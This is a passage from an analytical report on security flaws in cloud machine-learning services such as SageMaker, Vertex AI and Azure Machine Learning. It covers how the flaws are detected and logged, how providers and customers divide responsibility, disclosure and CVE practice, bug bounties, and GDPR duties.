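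Customers can't see everything that happens, so the lack of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence that there were none. On AWS, they can see quite a lot through CloudTrail, which records requests made in their account. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs a 16-day intrusion involving four accounts from CloudTrail records.

Several of the attacks described earlier would be much harder to trace, because they happen outside the customer's account or in a part of it that the provider doesn't log by default.

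| Action | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|
| Starting a SageMaker notebook or job under a stronger role | CloudTrail, with the requester, the role and the network address |
| Creating or editing a notebook's start-up script | CloudTrail, including the script |
| Editing an Azure notebook through the file share | Storage logs, if the customer has turned on detailed logging |
| Signing an Azure link with an account key | No record of the signing |
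| Copying other models in a Vertex AI tenant project | Google's project, where customers can't normally inspect the logs |
| Changing a file in a squatted bucket | The attacker's own account |

After a bucket-squatting attack, the company could find out that it doesn't own the bucket, but the attacker may have deleted the bucket by then.

Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* reports that the intruder in Sysdig's case started using Bedrock only after confirming that model request logging was off.

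### Detection rules published in 2026

In 2026, Elastic published two rules that automatically examine CloudTrail logs of SageMaker activity for customers who send those logs to Elastic's software.

The July rule flags anyone who passes a role to SageMaker that they have not used there in the past seven days. It should raise an alert if the retailer's analyst created a notebook under the payroll role. A new colleague's first training job would also raise one, and Elastic warns that new pipelines and team members will cause false alarms.

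The rule covers five kinds of request, while AWS requires permission to pass a role for 17. It does not cover creating a model. The rule also treats everyone who signs in through the same role as one user. If the analyst shared a sign-in role with someone who had started a payroll job that week, her notebook would not trigger an alert.

Elastic's June rule searches start-up scripts for signs of reverse shells, requests for credentials from the metadata service, cryptocurrency miners and programs that download and run other code. Elastic acknowledges that an attacker can avoid the rule by disguising the script. The analyst might not need to, because a short script that used AWS's own tools to copy the payroll to another bucket would contain none of these signs. Elastic recommends a broader rule that reports every change to a start-up script, which would catch the analyst's change but also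 report every routine update.

Both rules run every ten minutes. The intruder in Sysdig's case needed eight to take over the account.

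## How the providers divided responsibility for these flaws

If someone used one of these attacks against the retailer, it would want to know which repairs were its responsibility and which were its provider's. AWS, Google and Microsoft have each published general guidance on this, but none of it clearly covers the case where someone at the customer misuses an identity that the provider created with broad permissions.

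### What the providers promise

AWS calls its own share of responsibility "security of the cloud" and the customer's share "security in the cloud". For generative AI, AWS sorts projects into five groups, from staff using a public chatbot to a company training its own model. The customer's responsibility grows as it builds more of the system itself.

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI separates the platform that runs a model, the application built on it and the way people use that application. A customer that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the responsibility for the platform and application to Microsoft, while one that trains its own models takes on much more. Under Microsoft's general shared responsibility model, customers always remain responsible for their data, their accounts and who has access.

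Google uses the phrase "shared fate" to mean that it should help customers set up their systems safely as well as secure its own.

For ordinary software flaws, the division is fairly clear, with whoever ran the software responsible for making sure it was safe. In October 2023, Google Cloud warned of flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving models, that could let an attacker take over a server whose management controls were exposed. Customers who served models through Vertex AI's ready-made containers didn't have to do anything, because Google had not exposed those controls. Customers who ran the same containers elsewhere had to protect them. Later that month, Google repaired its ready-made images for machine learning virtual machines and told customers to adopt the new ones "as per the shared responsibility model".

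That rule doesn't work as well for workload identities. A SageMaker execution role belongs to the customer, who can edit it, so AWS can reasonably hold the customer responsible for it. But AWS wrote the broad policy that its console attaches. In Azure, the customer chooses who creates a compute instance, but code on the instance can act as that person by default because Microsoft designed it that way.

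Google has the weakest case for holding customers responsible, because it chooses both the default account and that account's role, although customers still decide who may run code. "Shared fate" suggests that Google should take responsibility for the default, but Google told XM Cyber that the default was working as intended.

### The disclosures compared

The table covers the main disclosures. A dash means that the date is unknown.

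| Finding | Reported | Published | Provider's view | What changed | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: storage keys in logs | August 2022 | February 2023 | Vulnerability | Keys removed from logs and settings files | Nothing specified |
| Azure: copied instance certificate | April 7, 2023 | August 9, 2023 | Low-severity flaw | Fixed by January 2024 | Nothing specified |
| SageMaker: predictable bucket names | February 16, 2024 | August 2024 | Flaw | Service uses another name if the first is taken | Nothing |
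| SageMaker: moving between domains | — | 2024 | Avoidable by following guidance | No change announced | Replace the broad policy |
| Vertex AI: custom jobs and copied models | — | November 2024 | Flaws | Fixes not described | Nothing specified |
| SageMaker: default access to all buckets | — | 2025 | "Operating as expected" | Narrower policy for new roles | Narrow old roles |
| Azure: edited pipeline scripts | — | 2025 | Intended | Jobs run from saved copies of the code | Limit write access to storage |
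| SageMaker: notebook start-up scripts | — | December 2025 | No public reply | Warnings in documentation | Limit who can edit scripts |
| Vertex AI: shell for Viewers, altered agent tools | — | January 15, 2026 | "Working as intended" | No fix announced | Limit the permissions involved |
| Vertex AI: bucket names in Experiments | — | February 20, 2026 | High-severity flaw | Default bucket removed | Nothing, according to Google |
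| Vertex AI: agents' default account | — | March 2026 | No verdict published | Documentation and deployment process | Attach their own account |
| Vertex AI: hijacked model uploads | March 5, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | Top-severity flaw | Random bucket names, then an ownership check | Update the library |
| Azure: credentials shown to Readers | — | — | Flaw | Permissions corrected | Nothing specified |

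### How long repairs took

AWS confirmed its fix for the SageMaker bucket flaw 38 days after Aqua Security reported it. Google released its first fix for hijacked model uploads after 26 days and completed the repair after 41. According to Hadad, Google gave the report top priority within four days and top severity a day later.

The time AWS took to confirm repairs varied even for a single type of mistake. Aqua Security found predictable bucket names in several AWS services. AWS confirmed its first repair of CloudFormation in 29 days but took 129 days to confirm the one for Service Catalog, which companies use to offer approved software to their staff. CodeStar, a tool for managing software projects, had the same problem, but AWS considered it resolved because it had stopped new customers from creating projects there and planned to retire the service.

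Severity doesn't explain the differences well. Microsoft took 18 days to fix an Azure Machine Learning flaw that it rated low-risk (Microsoft, 2023). Orca Security had found the flaw, a server-side request forgery that let a signed-in user make the service send requests on their behalf. It exposed no sensitive data or tokens. The flaw that let an intruder use a copied instance certificate to obtain new storage keys, even after the customer had replaced the old ones, was still unfixed after 124 days.

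Some of these flaws are easier to fix than others. A programmer can add a check on who owns a bucket in a few lines of code, but changing how a machine proves its identity may affect every machine that Microsoft runs for customers.

These figures come from a handful of cases, and the provider had accepted nearly all of them as flaws. When a provider calls a behavior intended, there is no repair time to measure, so the dates are little help in estimating how long customers wait for a change to a risky default. For instance, Orca Security didn't publish the date it reported the Azure pipeline problem, so outsiders can't work out how long Microsoft took to start running jobs from saved copies.

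### Attacks from outside and from inside

The table suggests that providers acknowledge and fix flaws that outsiders can exploit, but often call the behavior intended when an attack starts from access that the customer has granted. All three bucket-squatting flaws fit this pattern, because the attacker had no account at the victim's company, and AWS and Google changed their software.

A fourth, later case involved predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a product for searching online shops, according to the vulnerability tracker vuln.today. Someone who knew another customer's project number could read and change the catalogue data that customer was importing. Google fixed this on its own servers by April 27, 2026, and customers did not have to act.

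The other ten findings in the table involve either a person with some access or code already running in the customer's environment. Providers treated four of them as flaws. For the other six, they defended the behaviour, blamed the customer's set-up or did not say publicly whether it was a flaw. Yet AWS narrowed its default policy, Microsoft changed how pipelines run and Google changed how customers deploy agents.

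Whether an attacker already has authorised access does not reliably predict how the provider will respond. Microsoft corrected the permissions that let a user with Azure's Reader role fetch passwords, although that user was authorised. Amazon also fixed the mistake that let a SageMaker user regain root access after an administrator had turned it off. Both flaws let users bypass a limit that the provider had promised to enforce.

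A flaw in Integration Connectors, a Google product that links a company's applications, is even closer to the attacks on service agents. A signed-in attacker could attach a service account that they had no right to use and take over the whole project. Google Cloud rated the flaw as high severity, fixed it in December 2025 and assigned it CVE-2026-4644.

Providers also did not treat every attack by outsiders as something to fix in the product. Tenable reported that an attacker could get past customers' firewalls by making a trusted Azure service send requests. The firewall rules relied on service tags, which are Microsoft's labels for the network addresses of its services, and Azure Machine Learning was among the services affected. Microsoft responded with guidance that service tags are not a security boundary and that customers also need to check who is making a request.

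A provider is more likely to accept responsibility for a flaw if it thinks the attacker broke one of its rules. Microsoft can see that a check is missing when a user with the Reader role obtains a password that the role was never meant to reveal. But if a training job reads a file that its service agent is allowed to read, Google considers the check to have worked.

This explains the responses better, but it also lets the provider decide who is responsible by how it writes the rules. For example, Google said that even a Viewer getting a root shell on a Ray cluster was intended.

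### Where Google now checks both identities

Google has changed this kind of design in other services. Cloud Build, which builds software from source code, sometimes needs a stored password to connect to a code repository. For some connections, Google Cloud used to check only whether the service agent could read the password, so a user who couldn't read it might have been able to use it through the service agent.

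In mid-2026, Google began checking that both the user and the service agent had permission, a change it rated low severity. It announced the same change for Developer Connect, a service for linking code repositories, and rated that one medium.

These are confused deputy problems, as when the retailer's analyst reads the payroll through a training job. Google evidently doesn't think a service agent's permission is always enough. XM Cyber could fairly ask why Google should check the user's permission for a stored password but not for a bucket of payroll files.

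Google has a practical reason not to check the user's permissions every time a training job opens a file. Cloud Build reads a known password at a known time, so it can check the user then. But a training job may run for days and open files that nobody listed in advance. Checking each time would require Google to keep the user's permissions attached to the job long after they had logged off, and to decide what to do if they left their company before the job finished.

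Google could avoid this by checking the user once, when the job starts. AWS does this when someone passes a role, as does Google when someone attaches a custom service account. A similar check for the default service agent would test whether the user may use that account, not whether they may read each file. Google would then have to give many existing users a new permission, or their jobs would fail.

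### The argument over defaults

Providers mainly argue that anyone allowed to deploy code, or to change the files that contain it, is trusted with whatever that code can do. Any other rule would be hard to apply, because a cloud service can't tell whether a script is reading customer records to train a model or to steal them, but the customer knows what its analysts are supposed to be doing.

This argument works well when someone knowingly gives a colleague permission to run jobs, but less well when the permission has a harmless-sounding name, as with Google's Viewer role, or when the code runs under someone else's identity, as on Azure's compute instances.

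Providers also argue that narrower defaults would break working systems. AWS had good reason to worry about this when it left old SageMaker roles unchanged. Had it narrowed them, a job that had trained a retailer's sales forecast every night for years could have failed because its role could no longer access a bucket.

But the risk of breaking jobs applies only to existing customers. AWS has shown that a provider can treat new customers differently by applying a narrower storage policy to new roles. Google could do the same by giving new agents their own identities by default, since it already recommends them.

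A narrow default would still cause new customers some inconvenience. Their first training job might fail with a permissions error, and the data scientist would have to find out which permission was missing. But fixing the error requires someone to decide what the job should be able to access, whereas under a broad default the job runs and nothing draws attention to the other files it could have read.

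A data scientist with a deadline could give a job full access to storage to get past a permission error, leaving the company with the broad permissions that a narrow default was supposed to prevent. A narrow default helps most when the provider also makes it easy to add access to one bucket at a time.

Researchers' main objection is that customers often cannot see or edit the permissions the provider has set. Unit 42 objected to the fixed scopes on a deployed agent's token, and customers also couldn't edit the permissions of Vertex AI's default serving account. If that account can read every deployed model, it makes little sense to tell customers to give each identity only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege).

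Being able to replace the default account weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A company first has to know that the account exists and that its access is unusually broad, and Shparaga and Hasson call service agents "invisible".

Google's documentation helps, particularly since the changes that followed Unit 42's research. Unit 42 accepts this but warns that even when Google documents a behaviour, "its security implications may not be immediately obvious".

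The researchers' companies have a commercial interest in such findings, so the conditions of each attack deserve close examination, but that interest is irrelevant to whether users with Google's Viewer role should have a root shell.

The providers have the better case for holding customers responsible when the customer can change a setting and has been clearly warned about it, but a poor one when the customer can't change it at all. In most of the disputed findings, the customer could have changed the default but had little reason to suspect that it needed changing. Providers are better placed to prevent those problems because they can change a default for every new customer, while each customer would have to discover the danger separately.

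### How customers hear about a flaw

A company normally learns about a flaw in its software from a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. The CVE programme gives each publicly known vulnerability a number that everyone can use to refer to it.

For years, cloud providers did not disclose flaws they could repair themselves. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that providers saw no need to tell customers who had nothing to install. In June 2024, Microsoft decided to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act. Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google adopted a similar policy later that year, with an advisory in its security bulletins for each such flaw. AWS was also issuing CVE numbers for its cloud products by then.

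The policy helps customers even when they can't install anything, because they may still need to replace exposed passwords or search their logs.

However, Microsoft's policy covers only critical flaws. In May 2024, Microsoft fixed several Azure Machine Learning flaws that Wiz and Tenable had found, including server-side request forgery. Microsoft's *Mitigating SSRF Vulnerabilities Impacting Azure Machine Learning* (2024) described the risk as exposed information and interrupted service, and said an investigation had found no sign of exploitation. Microsoft announced these flaws in the same month as its new policy, but stack.watch lists no Azure Machine Learning CVEs for 2024.

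Microsoft had started to publish flaws that it might previously have fixed without announcing them, so the six that the tracker lists from April 2025 onwards don't necessarily mean that the service had become less secure.

### Which disclosures received a CVE

Few of the findings in the table have a CVE number. Microsoft assigned one to the exposure of storage keys in Azure's logs, and Google assigned one to the bucket flaw in Vertex AI Experiments. The SageMaker bucket flaw seems to have none. *Critical AWS Vulnerabilities Allow S3 Attack Bonanza* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that an AWS spokesperson said AWS had fixed the flaw and that "no customer action is required".

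Behaviour that a provider calls intended doesn't receive a CVE number either, because the records are for vulnerabilities and the provider usually decides what counts as one in its own service. A scanner that relies on these records won't warn the retailer that its Viewers can open a shell on a Ray cluster. It would need a separate rule for risky settings, of the kind that companies such as Orca Security and Tenable sell.

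The most surprising omission is the flaw that let attackers hijack model uploads, which is also missing from Google's bulletins. The CVE programme's rules, as Microsoft quotes them, encourage providers to assign a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if other people need to act or assess their own risk. The upload flaw met both conditions, since Google gave it top severity and customers had to update the library themselves.

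Google wasn't obliged to assign a number, because under the rules a provider only "should" do so. But the fix had been visible in the library's public source code since March 31. An attacker could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and customers with an old version had no bulletin about the need to update quickly.

The record for Vertex AI Experiments has a misleading "exclusively hosted service" label. Microsoft applies it to flaws that need no action, and lets customers filter its vulnerability list by that label. A company that ignored every record with this label would have missed the Experiments flaw.

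OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, includes an advisory from GitHub that rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. A scanner that compares a company's Python libraries with that database could still have warned the company about the old version, regardless of Google's label.

Wiz has kept a separate database of cloud vulnerabilities since 2022. It held nearly 200 entries when Google announced its policy, according to Kovacs. A security team can use it to learn about past problems that never had a CVE, but only if somebody has published them.

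### What bug bounties reward

Providers also show which flaws matter to them by choosing which ones earn a bug bounty, a payment to a researcher who reports a flaw privately. Google opened a bug bounty programme just for its cloud products in October 2024 (Cote and Tulasiram, 2024, *Introducing Google Cloud's new Vulnerability Reward Program*).

That programme paid the most for attacks in which the attacker had no relationship with the victim. In March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered between $50,000 and $101,010 for such attacks if they broke into the production environment of its most important cloud products. SecurityWeek reported a limit of $50,000 for other permission bypasses and for breaches between customers, plus a 50% bonus for an exceptionally good report. *StubZero* describes how one researcher received $148,337 for running code in Google Cloud's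 production environment.

Google had added a $250,000 prize by October 31, 2026, when *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000* (Antipov, 2026) reported it. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes it as a reward for architectural flaws that lead to administrator control. To win it, a researcher must show that they could take full control of any Google Cloud project or organisation they chose.

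The conditions for the top bounty exclude almost everything in the table. According to *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026), the attack can't rely on stolen credentials, any action by a user or an existing foothold in the victim's project. This excludes XM Cyber's attack, because its Viewer already has a foothold. The hijacked model upload probably wouldn't qualify either, because it needs a data scientist to upload and then deploy a model, and it didn't give Hadad control of the data scientist's project.

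It makes sense to pay most for these attacks, since a stranger who can take over any project threatens every customer. But the prize gives independent researchers little reason to spend months studying what a Viewer or a junior analyst can do. Security companies do most of that work, because they can earn their money back by selling protection against what they find.

The programme also limits what researchers can prove. Google tells them to attack only their own accounts and never to open anyone else's data, according to SecurityWeek. This rule protects customers and helps explain why Unit 42 copied only its own company's models. For the new prize, Google provides a service account as a target, so researchers can prove unauthorised access without touching a customer's project.

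Google processed 1,774 reports through the cloud programme in 2025 and rewarded 143 researchers, according to SecurityWeek. Google said several of the reports had led to "significant architectural changes" in its products, but didn't name them in that account.

Automated tools have since made sorting the reports harder. Michael Cote, who leads the programme, told Sugue that the number of reports had grown tremendously while the number of valid ones had stayed about the same for 18 months. An employee with hundreds of reports to read may be tempted to quickly close one whose permissions all match the documentation.

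### When researchers publish without a fix

Cote also objected to researchers who publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. Providers usually get 90 days to produce a fix, and customers get another 30 to install it. Cote warned that early publication puts customers in danger because attackers now use language models to turn published details into working attacks.

Google's flaws in this table mostly support that arrangement. Hadad waited until June 16 to publish, 62 days after Google completed the repair. An attacker who read the article could use the method only against customers who had not updated.

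The arrangement offers no obvious way to handle behaviour that the provider won't change. Shparaga and Hasson published their findings while the risky defaults were still in place, which could have helped an attacker. But Google had called the defaults intended and hadn't promised a fix. If the researchers had waited for one, customers might never have learned that they should check who held the Viewer role.

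When a provider decides that customers are responsible for managing a problem, it should make sure they hear about it. Google and Microsoft did this partly by revising their documentation. AWS went further with its old SageMaker roles and emailed the customers who needed to change them. An email is much more likely than a documentation update to reach someone who set up a platform two years ago and has had no reason to read the manual since.

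### Legal duties

The law may divide the work differently from the providers' own responsibility models. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer is the "controller" of its shoppers' and employees' data because it decides why and how to use that data. A cloud provider that handles the data on the retailer's behalf is a "processor".

The GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to take security measures that suit the risk. The controller must also protect personal data by default, for example by limiting who can access it. The retailer therefore couldn't excuse a payroll leak just because Google had chosen the service agent's permissions. A regulator could reasonably ask why the retailer kept using that account for jobs that didn't need the payroll.

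The regulator could also ask whether an account that can read every bucket is a suitable measure on the provider's side. Google would presumably point to its documentation and the custom accounts it offers. That defence would be stronger for a training job, where the customer can choose another account, than for a flaw in infrastructure that only Google can access.

The GDPR also requires a processor to tell the controller without undue delay when it learns of a personal data breach. The controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. This duty applies only once personal data has actually been lost, or has been changed or accessed without permission. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on test data in their own account hasn't breached the retailer's data, so this rule doesn't require the provider to tell the retailer. Customers mostly depend on the provider's disclosure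 policy to learn about a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.
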